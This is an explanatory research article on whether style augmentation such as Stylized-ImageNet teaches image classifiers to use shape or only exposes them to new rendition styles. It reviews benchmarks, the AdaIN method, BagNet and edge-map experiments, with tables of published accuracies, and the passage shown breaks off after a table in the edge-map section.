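# Style augmentation and synthetic renditions: do they teach image classifiers shape, or only cover new styles?

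## Photographs, renditions and the idea of artificial coverage

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and names what it shows, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers in this line of research are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters over the image and combine their responses layer by layer. Researchers collect a large training set of images, each labeled with the correct class, and a procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, so nobody has to write rules for telling a goldfish from a box turtle. Accuracy is the share of images outside the training set that the network classifies correctly.

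ImageNet has been the standard training set for over a decade. Deng (2012), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition*, put the whole collection at 14 million images in 22 thousand categories, but most experiments use a smaller part that its makers prepared for an annual competition. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), that part has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, 120 of which are dog breeds. It also has 100,000 test images, but the organisers keep their labels hidden, so most researchers report accuracy on the validation images. To find candidate images, the organisers entered class names and synonyms into image search engines in several languages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each picture showed the class.

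The workers' instructions also specified "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.," as quoted in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020). A rendition is a depiction of an object that is not a photograph of it, such as a painting, cartoon, sketch or toy. Some renditions got through anyway, but a network that learns from ImageNet still learns almost entirely from one domain, meaning one family of images with a common manner of depiction.

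Domain shift occurs when a network trained on one domain has to work on another. It is a severe case of distribution shift, which is any systematic difference between training and test images. Even slight shifts lower accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the validation set from the same photo-sharing site and the same period, following the same instructions, including the ban on drawings. Widely used networks scored about 11 percentage points lower on the new set. When the researchers instead picked the photographs that workers had selected most often, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original. Renditions reduce accuracy far more. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network commonly used in such tests, misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs from 200 ImageNet classes; Hendrycks and colleagues measured an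 error rate of 63.9% on renditions of the same classes.

One easy response is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images and keeps their labels. Cropping and mirroring are the oldest kinds. Style augmentation changes texture and colour, for instance by redrawing each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, as in the dataset Stylized-ImageNet. This raises accuracy on renditions without adding any real, labelled ones to the training set, but researchers disagree about why.

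### Three test sets

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Mechanical Turk workers selected the correct images, and graduate students checked those by hand. The team used only 200 classes, partly because some objects rarely appear in art, with radiators harder to find than strawberries, and partly because few annotators can tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier. The dataset measures recognition across many styles, including sculptures and plush toys, whose surfaces and shadows are real but differ from those of the objects they depict.

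ImageNet-Sketch covers fewer styles than ImageNet-R but more classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, restricted the results to black and white, and deleted the bad matches. They aimed for 50 images per class and filled gaps by flipping and rotating the images they had. The dataset keeps all of ImageNet's terrier breeds, so it is hard for reasons unrelated to style. ImageNet-R also reuses its line drawings, excluding mirrored duplicates, all-black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class, so gains on both datasets are somewhat weaker evidence than gains on two independent ones.

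ImageNet-C contains no renditions at all. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the ImageNet validation photographs and degraded them by algorithm in 15 ways, among them noise, blur, simulated snow and fog, and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Their score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an older and weaker convolutional network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

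$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

and the average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100% by construction and a plain ResNet-50 scores 76.7%; lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions themselves, since the benchmark is meant to measure how networks cope with corruptions they have not met.

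### Degraded photographs are a different test

Much of the evidence on style augmentation concerns corruption robustness, or accuracy on degraded photographs such as those in ImageNet-C. A foggy photograph of an elephant still contains the texture of the elephant's skin, but a woodcut does not.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested 48 networks that share the ResNet-50 design and differ only in training. The table below shows five of them, with accuracies in per cent from the paper's supplement. The ImageNet-C column gives plain accuracy over 19 corruptions, the original 15 and four extra ones. Shape bias is measured on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. It is the number of decisions that name the shape's class, as a share of those that name either class.

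| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.15 | 41.12 | 36.16 | 24.09 | 0.21 |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 60.18 | 39.76 | 40.17 | 30.09 | 0.81 |
| Noisy photographs | 67.22 | 44.40 | 36.64 | 19.99 | 0.51 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.80 | 59.53 | 46.79 | 32.62 | 0.52 |
| Adversarial training, strongest | 54.53 | 28.78 | 34.84 | 18.57 | 0.72 |

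(AugMix chains simple image operations at random. DeepAugment passes photographs through a neural network with randomly disturbed workings. Adversarial training uses photographs with tiny changes computed to fool the network.)

Training on stylized photographs alone makes the network slightly worse on degraded photographs and clearly better on both sets of renditions. Training on noisy photographs improves the result on ImageNet-C by three points, barely improves it on ImageNet-R, and worsens it on sketches by four points. Networks that do better on degraded photographs often do better on renditions too, as the DeepAugment row shows, and Gavrikov and Keuper found positive correlations between most of their benchmarks. But the exceptions mean that a result on ImageNet-C is not enough to show how well a network recognizes drawings.

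*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), the largest survey of the question, evaluated 204 models and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, brought little or no robustness to natural shifts, which are differences between sets of unmodified images. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. The survey's seven natural shifts did not include a set of renditions such as ImageNet-R, from which Hendrycks and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion because training on artificially altered images clearly helped there.

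### Three accounts of the gains

The oldest explanation is that the network learns to recognise shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed a standard ResNet-50 an image of a cat with elephant skin, and its top prediction was Indian elephant, at 63.9%. They reported that the same architecture learns a "shape-based representation" when it is trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Humans have an average shape bias of 0.96 on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, so on this explanation the augmentation brings the network closer to human vision.

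A more modest explanation is that the network only learns to ignore texture. Texture invariance means giving the same answer when the texture changes, and a network can do that without recognising an object's whole shape. It might rely on short pieces of outline, such as the curve of a tusk or the edge of an ear. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time instead of setting them against each other, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape features even without special training. The errors that Wang and colleagues found on sketches are consistent with this. AlexNet mistook a stethoscope for a hook and a tricycle for a safety pin, errors that texture cannot explain and that apparently occurred because part of each drawing had the right curve.

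The third account concerns the training data. A training set covers a test domain when it contains images that resemble those in the domain, and augmentation may supply this coverage artificially by turning photographs into passable imitations of paintings or drawings. Real coverage clearly helps. Hendrycks and colleagues report that pretraining a large network on about a billion Instagram images cut its ImageNet-R error from 57.5% to 24.2%. They warn that Instagram is full of artistic renditions, so ImageNet-R may not have been a distribution shift for that network at all. By contrast, pretraining a ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet, which has ten times as many labelled images but the same ban on drawings, cut the error only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

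*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) has a more controlled comparison, using CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with captions. Its yardstick is effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues define as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are a model's accuracies on the standard and the shifted test set, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy reach. A CLIP model that saw only natural images matched one trained on the unfiltered web collection when the test images were natural too. On renditions its effective robustness was significantly lower. This is strong evidence that real renditions in training matter. Whether a photograph with a painted surface does the same job is a further question.

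The accounts can all be true of one training image, and they conflict only if someone claims that one of them is enough. If style augmentation redraws a photograph of an elephant with the brushwork of a landscape painting, the grey wrinkled skin disappears, so the network can no longer use it to identify the class. The outline remains for the network to learn from, and the picture now looks rather like the painted elephants in ImageNet-R. Coverage describes the training images, while shape recognition and texture invariance describe what the network does with any image, so coverage could even cause shape recognition.

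### What each account predicts

Taken alone, each leads to different expectations.

| | The network recognises shape | The network ignores texture | Training images resemble test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles unlike the augmentation | Gains wherever the object keeps its form | Gains wherever pieces of outline survive | Gains fade as the style grows more distant |
| Shape bias and accuracy | Rise together under every training method | Rise together, loosely | No link at equal resemblance |
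| Similarity to the test images and accuracy | Little link once texture is uninformative | Little link once texture is uninformative | Strong link |
| Tests of whole-shape processing | Scores improve | No improvement needed | No improvement needed |

Researchers can check for coverage by testing a classifier on new styles and measuring how similar the test images are to its training images. These methods do little to separate shape recognition from texture invariance, because most renditions that preserve an object's form also preserve the pieces of its outline. Separating the two requires tests of whole-shape (configural) processing, which check whether the network uses the arrangement of an object's parts, for example by testing whether it responds differently when all the parts are present but in the wrong places.

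Shape bias is a poor test of whether augmentation teaches shape or only covers new styles. It is a ratio that measures how often a network follows shape rather than texture, not how well it uses either cue. In the table of five networks, noise training and the DeepAugment mixture give almost the same shape bias, 0.51 and 0.52, yet the DeepAugment network is ten points more accurate on ImageNet-R and more than twelve on ImageNet-Sketch. Part of that difference arises because it is also more accurate on ordinary photographs. The strongest adversarial training raises shape bias to 0.72 but leaves accuracy on renditions below that of the untreated network.

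Across all the networks without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate positive correlation between shape bias and accuracy on what they call concepts, a category that averages results on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a set of stylized photographs. The stylized photographs probably inflate the correlation, since style transfer also produced the images used to measure shape bias. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correlation was strongly negative.

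Wang and colleagues penalised AlexNet during training whenever a small patch of the image was enough to predict the class, hoping the network would rely on global structure instead. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose only from 12.04% to 13.06%, with 1,617 sketches newly right and 1,098 newly wrong. But the penalty acted only on an early layer, where each patch is tiny, so the network could still use larger fragments of outline. The small gain is therefore only weak evidence against shape recognition as such.

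### How much a technique imports

If the gains come from coverage, techniques that take more from the test domain should do better, so it helps to rank them by what they take from it.

Random filters use no artwork or other outside material. They pass each photograph through a convolution with randomly drawn weights, which scrambles colour and fine texture. DeepAugment is similar. Its standard version uses one network built for image compression and another built for sharpening images, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights also produce useful distortions.

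Stylized-ImageNet gives photographs the surface appearance of real paintings, so a network trained on it sees styles from part of the test domain. The network does not learn from the paintings how artists draw an elephant, because every outline still comes from a photograph and the paintings have no class labels.

Generators trained on captioned renditions bring in the most outside information. A text-to-image model trained on many drawings with the word "elephant" in their captions has, in effect, been trained on labelled renditions. When it produces a cartoon elephant for the classifier's training set, it reproduces the shapes cartoonists draw as well as their style, including big ears and stubby legs that the photograph lacked. Any gain may therefore owe a good deal to the real drawings in the generator's training data.

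An early comparison at the lower end of the ranking goes against coverage. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, trained AlexNet with random filters and raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 10.28% to 18.09%. An AlexNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 17.62%. The paintings bought no advantage, even though the stylized network had a head start from earlier training on photographs. (If the right class need only appear among the network's five best guesses, the stylized network leads by a little, 36.22% to 35.40%.)

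An augmentation that imports nothing can still produce images that resemble renditions. Some random filters respond mainly to edges, and a photograph filtered this way can look much like a pencil drawing. Painted styles, however, are full of colour, which ImageNet-Sketch lacks. The ranking is based on where the training images came from, so their similarity to the test images has to be measured separately.

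## Stylized-ImageNet: replacing object textures with painting styles

Stylized-ImageNet is the best-known example of style augmentation and the main basis for the claim that such training teaches shape. Geirhos and Michaelis built it after an experiment in which people and networks classified the same pictures, designed to have conflicting shape and texture cues.

### The cue-conflict test

The team first reduced 160 photographs of objects to black silhouettes and to line drawings of their edges. Convolutional networks did much worse than people on both. This could mean that the networks need texture, or that networks trained on photographs do badly on other kinds of images. The researchers therefore wanted pictures that still had rich surfaces, but whose texture and shape matched different objects.

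The images covered 16 broad categories, such as bear, bottle, car and knife. The shapes came from the 160 photographs of single objects on a white background. The textures came from 48 other images, three per category. For animals, these show patches of skin or fur. For manufactured things, they show many copies of the same object, so many bottles side by side count as "bottle texture". All four networks in the study classified all of these source images correctly, so a network that ignored a cue did not do so simply because it could not recognise it in the original.

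A slow, early style transfer method then combined shapes and textures into 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. In 80 of them, the shape and texture come from the same category, so these images do not count towards the score. Participants saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture and said that no answer was right or wrong.

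People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The study had 97 observers across nine experiments, but only ten did this task with neutral instructions. Another ten were told to name the texture and ignore the shape, and they still showed a substantial shape bias.

The score is only approximate. It leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. When Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran six networks on the 1,200 conflicting images, each network named one of the two correct categories on only 669 to 877 of them. The score also depends on the software. According to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), the original team later repeated the test with versions of the networks from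 another programming library, and AlexNet dropped from 42.9% to 25.3% and VGG-16 from 17.2% to 9.2%, while ResNet-50 stayed at 22.1%. A difference of a few points between two networks therefore means little, but none of this casts doubt on the gap between 22% and 96%. It is harder to tell whether a high score shows that a network uses an object's whole shape, and later researchers built separate tests for that.

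### How AdaIN repaints a photograph

If networks rely on texture because it is so useful for classifying ImageNet photographs, then training them on images whose textures don't predict the class should change what they learn. Testing this required restyling more than a million photographs. The method used to make the cue-conflict images adjusts each picture in many small steps, which can take minutes. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) had just introduced AdaIN, a method nearly a thousand times faster.

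AdaIN does not work on pixels directly. It first passes the photograph and the painting through the early layers of VGG-19, a network already trained on ImageNet. These layers turn each picture into a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly some local pattern appears at each position. Write $x$ for a channel of the photograph and $y$ for the same channel of the painting. With $\mu$ for the mean over all positions and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, the operation is

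$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y)$$

Suppose a channel responds to thick brushstrokes, and its value is 1 over half of the photograph and 3 over the other half. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the painting has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in that channel, the 1s become 6 and the 3s become 14. The whole picture now has strong brushstrokes, but the response is still higher in the same half. A second network, the decoder, turns the altered channels back into an image. Huang and Belongie trained it on roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings, with one penalty for losing the content and another for failing to match the painting's means and standard deviations.

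The painting supplies only two numbers per channel. These carry no information about where things are in the painting, so the outlines in the result come from the photograph.

Geirhos and Michaelis applied AdaIN at full strength to the training and validation images of ImageNet, using styles from Painter by Numbers, a Kaggle collection of 79,434 paintings. They restyled each photograph once, with a randomly drawn painting, and kept its label, so the new texture was useless for predicting the class. They chose AdaIN partly for its speed and partly because the cue-conflict test images were made with a different method, so a network could not do well on the test merely by getting used to one program's output. This safeguard is only partial, since both methods match statistics of a network's channels and may leave similar traces.

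### Three networks behind the headline results

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) had a shape bias of 81%. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet had a top-5 accuracy of 16.4% on the stylized validation images, meaning that the right class was among its five best guesses for 16.4% of them. The network trained on SIN reached 82.6% on ordinary photographs.

This asymmetry is weaker evidence than it seems that shape is the more general cue. According to the paper's appendix, the stylized network started from the weights of a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet, because this gave better results throughout. Sixty passes through the stylized images may have overwritten much of that earlier learning, but the 82.6% still doesn't measure what a network can learn about photographs from stylized images alone.

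The researchers also trained a network on both datasets together, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ordinary ImageNet alone, and named the result Shape-ResNet. The table compares the four versions of ResNet-50. Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's first guess. The detection column gives a standard score for locating objects with boxes in a different collection of photographs, Pascal VOC 2007. The last column is the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

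| Training | ImageNet top-1 (%) | Detection score | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| SIN | 60.18 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| SIN and ImageNet together | 74.59 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Shape-ResNet (both, then ImageNet) | 76.72 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The 81% shape bias, better accuracy and better robustness reported in this work belong to three different networks, though summaries tend to list them as if one network had all three. The network with the 81% shape bias is 16 points less accurate than the ordinary network on ImageNet, no better at detection and slightly worse on corrupted photographs. Joint training reduced ImageNet-C error from 76.7 to 69.3, and Shape-ResNet had the best accuracy.

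The individual corruptions explain some of this. Training on SIN alone helps with noise. It lowers the error on Gaussian noise, for example, from 79.8 to 71.2, but raises the error on brightened images from 56.6 to 79.0 and on zoom blur from 79.9 to 90.9. Geirhos and Michaelis suggest that a network trained on paintings comes to depend on crisp edges because paintings contain a lot of fine, sharp detail. Joint training keeps the benefit on noise and avoids most of the damage, improving on the ordinary network for 13 of the 15 corruptions. The paper attributes the robustness to shape, a claim that *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) later tested with edge maps.

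### What the BagNet result proves

Geirhos and Michaelis also argued that SIN forces a network to combine information across long distances in the image. Their evidence came from BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, had designed so that they cannot do this. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which single-pixel filters replace many of the 3×3 ones. No unit then sees more than a small square patch, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. The network works out how strongly each patch suggests each class and averages the results. For class $c$ and $N$ patches, with $e_c$ for the evidence from one patch, the total is

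$$\ell_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_c(\text{patch}_i)$$

Rearranging the patches doesn't change this sum. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would count as better evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle. BagNets still do well on ordinary photographs, but they do much worse on stylized ones, as these top-5 accuracies show. Each network was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on.

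| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet (%) | Trained and tested on SIN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 10.0 |

The result shows that style transfer removes most of the useful information at the smallest scale. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 pixels reaches 70.0% accuracy on photographs but only 10.0% on stylized images. The full ResNet-50 reaches 79.0% on the same stylized images, so it must be using larger pieces of the image, or combinations of pieces, that BagNets cannot use.

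This result does not show that the ResNet-50 uses whole shapes. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the image, and BagNet-33 still classifies nearly half of the stylized images correctly without any information about how the patches fit together. The ResNet-50 could be using larger parts, such as an elephant's ear, a wheel or a dog's face, and the experiment included no BagNet with patches of that size. A larger window may also help because an edge broken up by brushstrokes is easier to follow when more of it is visible, even for a network that never relates one part of an object to another.

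Small patches can also contain pieces of shape as well as texture. Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that gave their networks the strongest evidence for each class. Some were textures, but flamingos were recognisable by their beaks and bridegrooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. For the tench, a large fish, the best evidence was often human fingers, because anglers like to hold the fish up for the camera. BagNet-9 may therefore fail on stylized images because the brushstrokes spoil small pieces of outline as well as replacing the original textures.

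More direct evidence suggests that training on SIN does not teach whole shapes. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested networks' sensitivity to an object's overall structure. The SIN-trained ResNet-50 scored 52.6%, below the ordinary network's 69.4%.

### A worked example with two cues

Random textures can turn a texture-biased classifier into a shape-biased one without making it any better at detecting shape, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there are two equally common classes, cats and elephants, and the classifier has a texture detector that is correct on 95% of ordinary photographs and a shape detector that is correct on 85%. Within each class, their errors are independent.

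The best way to combine such cues is to add up their log-odds. Let $t$ and $s$ be $+1$ when the texture and shape detectors point to "elephant" and $-1$ when they point to "cat". Then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{elephant})}{P(\text{cat})} = t\,w_t + s\,w_s, \qquad w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is how often a cue agrees with the label. Texture gets a weight of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ and shape a weight of $\ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$. Whenever they disagree, texture wins.

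If half of the training images now have random textures, the texture detector is right only half the time on those images, so it agrees with the label on $0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 72.5\%$ of all training images. Its weight falls to 0.97, while the weight of shape is still 1.73, so the classifier now follows shape whenever the two conflict.

| | Ordinary training | Half the textures random |
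|---|---|---|
| Weight of texture | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| Weight of shape | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Shape bias on conflicting images | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy on images with random texture | 50% | 85% |

Accuracy on images with random texture rises by 35 points and shape bias goes from one extreme to the other, but only the weights have changed; the shape detector is no better than before. The switch happens once a little over 22% of the textures are random, because texture then agrees with the label no more often than shape does. The result is the same whether the "shape" detector responds to a whole outline or a piece of one, as long as the cue survives the repainting.

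Unlike the classifier in this example, real networks can improve their detectors during training. Training on random textures encourages this, because better shape detection could fix the remaining errors. Real networks may also be able to distinguish stylized images from ordinary ones and weigh the cues differently in each. The example assumes that the classifier cannot do this, which is why it loses ten points on ordinary photographs. The ResNet-50 trained on both datasets lost only about 1.5 points. It may have kept using texture in photographs while ignoring it in stylized images, but the accuracies alone are not enough to confirm this.

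### Fine-tuning brings the texture bias back

The example also implies that the change is reversible. If training no longer includes the random textures, texture becomes reliable again, its weight returns to 2.94, and the classifier goes back to following texture when it conflicts with shape.

Chen and colleagues observed this in a real network. They measured a shape bias of 81.37% in the SIN-trained ResNet-50. After fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet, its shape bias fell to 20.3% (reported as a texture bias of 79.7%). The ordinary ResNet-50, which was never trained on stylized images, scored 22.2% in their tests, so the fine-tuned network was, if anything, slightly more biased towards texture.

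Chen and colleagues also examined what individual channels respond to, by comparing where each channel is active with regions that people had marked as objects, parts, textures or colours. The SIN-trained network had more colour and texture channels than the ordinary network and fewer object and part channels, which is surprising if it recognises objects by their shape. However, the researchers warn against reading too much into these labels, because removing a "texture" channel often damaged recognition by shape as well. Fine-tuning on photographs reduced the number of texture channels and increased the number of object and part channels.

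CLIP's shape bias also fell, even though CLIP was trained very differently, on captioned images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports a shape bias of 59.8% for a large CLIP model before fine-tuning on ImageNet and 32.1% after.

This makes it hard to credit Shape-ResNet's accuracy to shape. Shape-ResNet finished its training with 60 passes through ordinary ImageNet, the same treatment that restored the texture bias in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Before fine-tuning, Shape-ResNet had trained on both datasets, while their network, as they describe it, had trained only on stylized images. But joint training leaves texture partly useful, so there is no obvious reason why Shape-ResNet should have kept a shape bias that the other network lost. Fine-tuning also undid more than half of Shape-ResNet's gain in robustness, raising its ImageNet-C error from 69.3 to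 73.8.

The accuracy gain is only 0.59 of a percentage point, and Shape-ResNet had much more training than the ordinary network. It started from that network's weights, then went through a dataset twice as large 45 times before its 60 passes of fine-tuning. The extra training could account for some or all of the gain. Alternatively, the stylized images may have given the network a wider range of useful features, which it then combined with texture. The detection scores fit this explanation better than the shape account. The network with the 81% shape bias detects objects no better than the ordinary one, and the best detector is the network that was then fine-tuned on photographs.

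A network can do better on renditions without giving up texture. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) presents a method that trains a ResNet-50 to use both shape and texture, and reports 40.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R, against 36.2% for ordinary training. Gavrikov and Keuper measured about the same ImageNet-R accuracy for the network trained on SIN alone, but that network lost 16 points of accuracy on photographs.

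### Later uses of style transfer

Most later work applied style transfer to tasks where the test images are photographs. These tasks help show whether style augmentation teaches shape or only covers new styles, because training images that resemble paintings do not directly cover photographs.

In *Style Augmentation*, Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues (2018) used random styles instead of those of individual paintings. Their style transfer network describes any style by a list of 100 numbers. They computed these lists for the Painter by Numbers collection, fitted a normal distribution to them, and drew new styles from it. They could also blend the random style with the photograph's own, and an equal blend worked best. Restyling took about two milliseconds per image, fast enough to run during training.

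They tested this on Office, which has pictures of 31 kinds of office objects from three sources: Amazon product listings, a good digital camera and a webcam. They trained each network on two sources and tested it on the third. Since restyling changes colour and contrast as well as texture, they compared it with colour jitter, which randomly varies hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. The table gives accuracies for InceptionV3, another convolutional network.

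| Test source | No augmentation (%) | Colour jitter (%) | Restyling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 68.4 | 72.6 | 76.5 |
| Digital camera | 72.1 | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| Amazon | 15.2 | 18.5 | 21.5 |

Colour jitter accounts for much of the gain, and for most of it with the digital camera. The remaining three or four points are evidence that disregarding texture helps even when no test image looks painted. Style transfer was not always the strongest single technique. With a ResNet-50 tested on the digital camera, style transfer alone reached 61.4%, a mixture of seven conventional augmentations reached 77.8%, and the two together reached 92.2%.

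Jackson and colleagues interpret style augmentation as passing on knowledge from another classifier at least as much as from the paintings. A style transfer network learns to change a picture in ways that barely affect the deeper layers of a VGG network, which had already been trained to recognise objects. On their account, a classifier that learns to ignore the restyling is therefore learning to ignore changes that VGG already ignores.

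Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Texture-Aware Strategies for Subregion Style Transfer Augmentation*, used Jackson and colleagues' method to restyle only parts of each photograph in STL-10, which has ten classes and only 5,000 labelled training images. A ResNet-50 with ordinary augmentation reached 76.05% accuracy. Restyling random regions raised this to 79.21%, and restyling one random region and one with especially busy texture raised it to 81.70%. They conclude that the network learned more robust "structural representations", but they did not test whether it relied on shape. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank from 14.6 points to about one, so a simpler explanation is that restyling made a small training set harder to memorise.

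Umakantha, Semedo and colleagues (2021), in *How to augment your ViTs?*, used no artwork in their version, StyleAug. It takes the style from another photograph in the same training batch and then mixes the result about equally with the original. They designed it with vision transformers in mind, networks that cut an image into patches and let every patch influence every other from the first layer on. In its best-performing form, StyleAug comes with a consistency loss, a penalty on the network for giving different answers to an image and two restyled copies of it. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the three sets of predicted class probabilities and $M$ is their average, the penalty is

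$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M)$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero only when all three predictions agree, so it trains texture invariance directly and contains nothing about shape. Of the augmentations the team compared on a small vision transformer, StyleAug gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet, the highest accuracy on ImageNet-C and the highest shape bias. On a ResNet-50 it again gave the highest shape bias, but two augmentations that use no style transfer, AugMix and RandAugment, were more accurate on both ordinary and corrupted photographs.

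Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, moved from classification to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or person. In this task, texture also helps locate borders, since it often changes where one object meets another. To make such changes uninformative, they divided each image into irregular tiles, called Voronoi cells, by scattering random points over it and assigning every pixel to its nearest point. They then used AdaIN to give each cell the style of a different painting, so texture changed abruptly in the middle of cars and buildings.

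They trained a convolutional network, DeepLabV3+, and a transformer, SegFormer, from scratch on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes. Their robustness score is average segmentation quality on degraded images as a percentage of quality on clean ones. It rose from 27.08 to 53.91 for DeepLabV3+ with 16 cells per image, and from 32.54 to 57.80 for SegFormer with four. Because the score is a ratio, lower quality on clean images raises it for a given quality on degraded images, and the networks trained on stylized images did lose some quality on clean ones. Restyling only a quarter or half of the cells avoided nearly all of that loss and kept part of the benefit.

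The study measured shape bias by comparing how well a network segments images with the texture smoothed away and how well it segments images cut into shuffled pieces. It did not use cue-conflict images. By this measure, the shape bias of DeepLabV3+ rose by more than 30 points whenever the whole image was restyled, whether with one painting or with many. But robustness to degraded images improved only when several styles appeared in the same picture. With a single painting per image, it stayed close to that of the network trained on ordinary photographs.

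## Edge maps and stylized edges: separating shape bias from robustness

Restyling a photograph makes the object's texture useless for predicting the class, which pushes a network towards shape. It also exposes the network to a much wider range of surfaces and colours. Either change could make a network more robust. Geirhos and Michaelis reported that Stylized-ImageNet improves robustness "in a very general way" and credited shape, but their training images always combined the two changes.

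In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi and colleagues used edge maps to test whether shape bias makes networks robust. An edge map keeps only the outlines in a photograph, so a network trained on edge maps can't rely on texture, and all edge maps have the same plain style. If shape bias is what makes networks robust, training on edge maps should make them at least as robust as training on stylized photographs.

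### Six ways to train the same network

The team used a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, including scorpion, teapot and sports car. These classes had 25,784 training photographs and 1,000 validation photographs in total. A neural network converted each photograph into an edge map, which marks every pixel as edge or no edge. The team could then apply painting styles to the edge maps, or average a stylized edge map with the original photograph, pixel by pixel.

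Every network except the one trained only on photographs (IN) was trained in two stages. It first went through its special images 75 times, then went 75 times through a mixture that was half ordinary photographs. In the second stage, errors on plain or stylized edge maps counted a hundredth as much as errors on photographs, because a higher weight reduced accuracy on photographs. All the networks ended at about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so general classification ability doesn't explain the differences below.

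| Network | Special training images | Shape decisions (of 100) | Texture decisions (of 100) | Accuracy on degraded photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN | None | 11 | 39 | 64.69 |
| SIN | Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.64 |
| E | Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.01 |
| SE | Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.81 |
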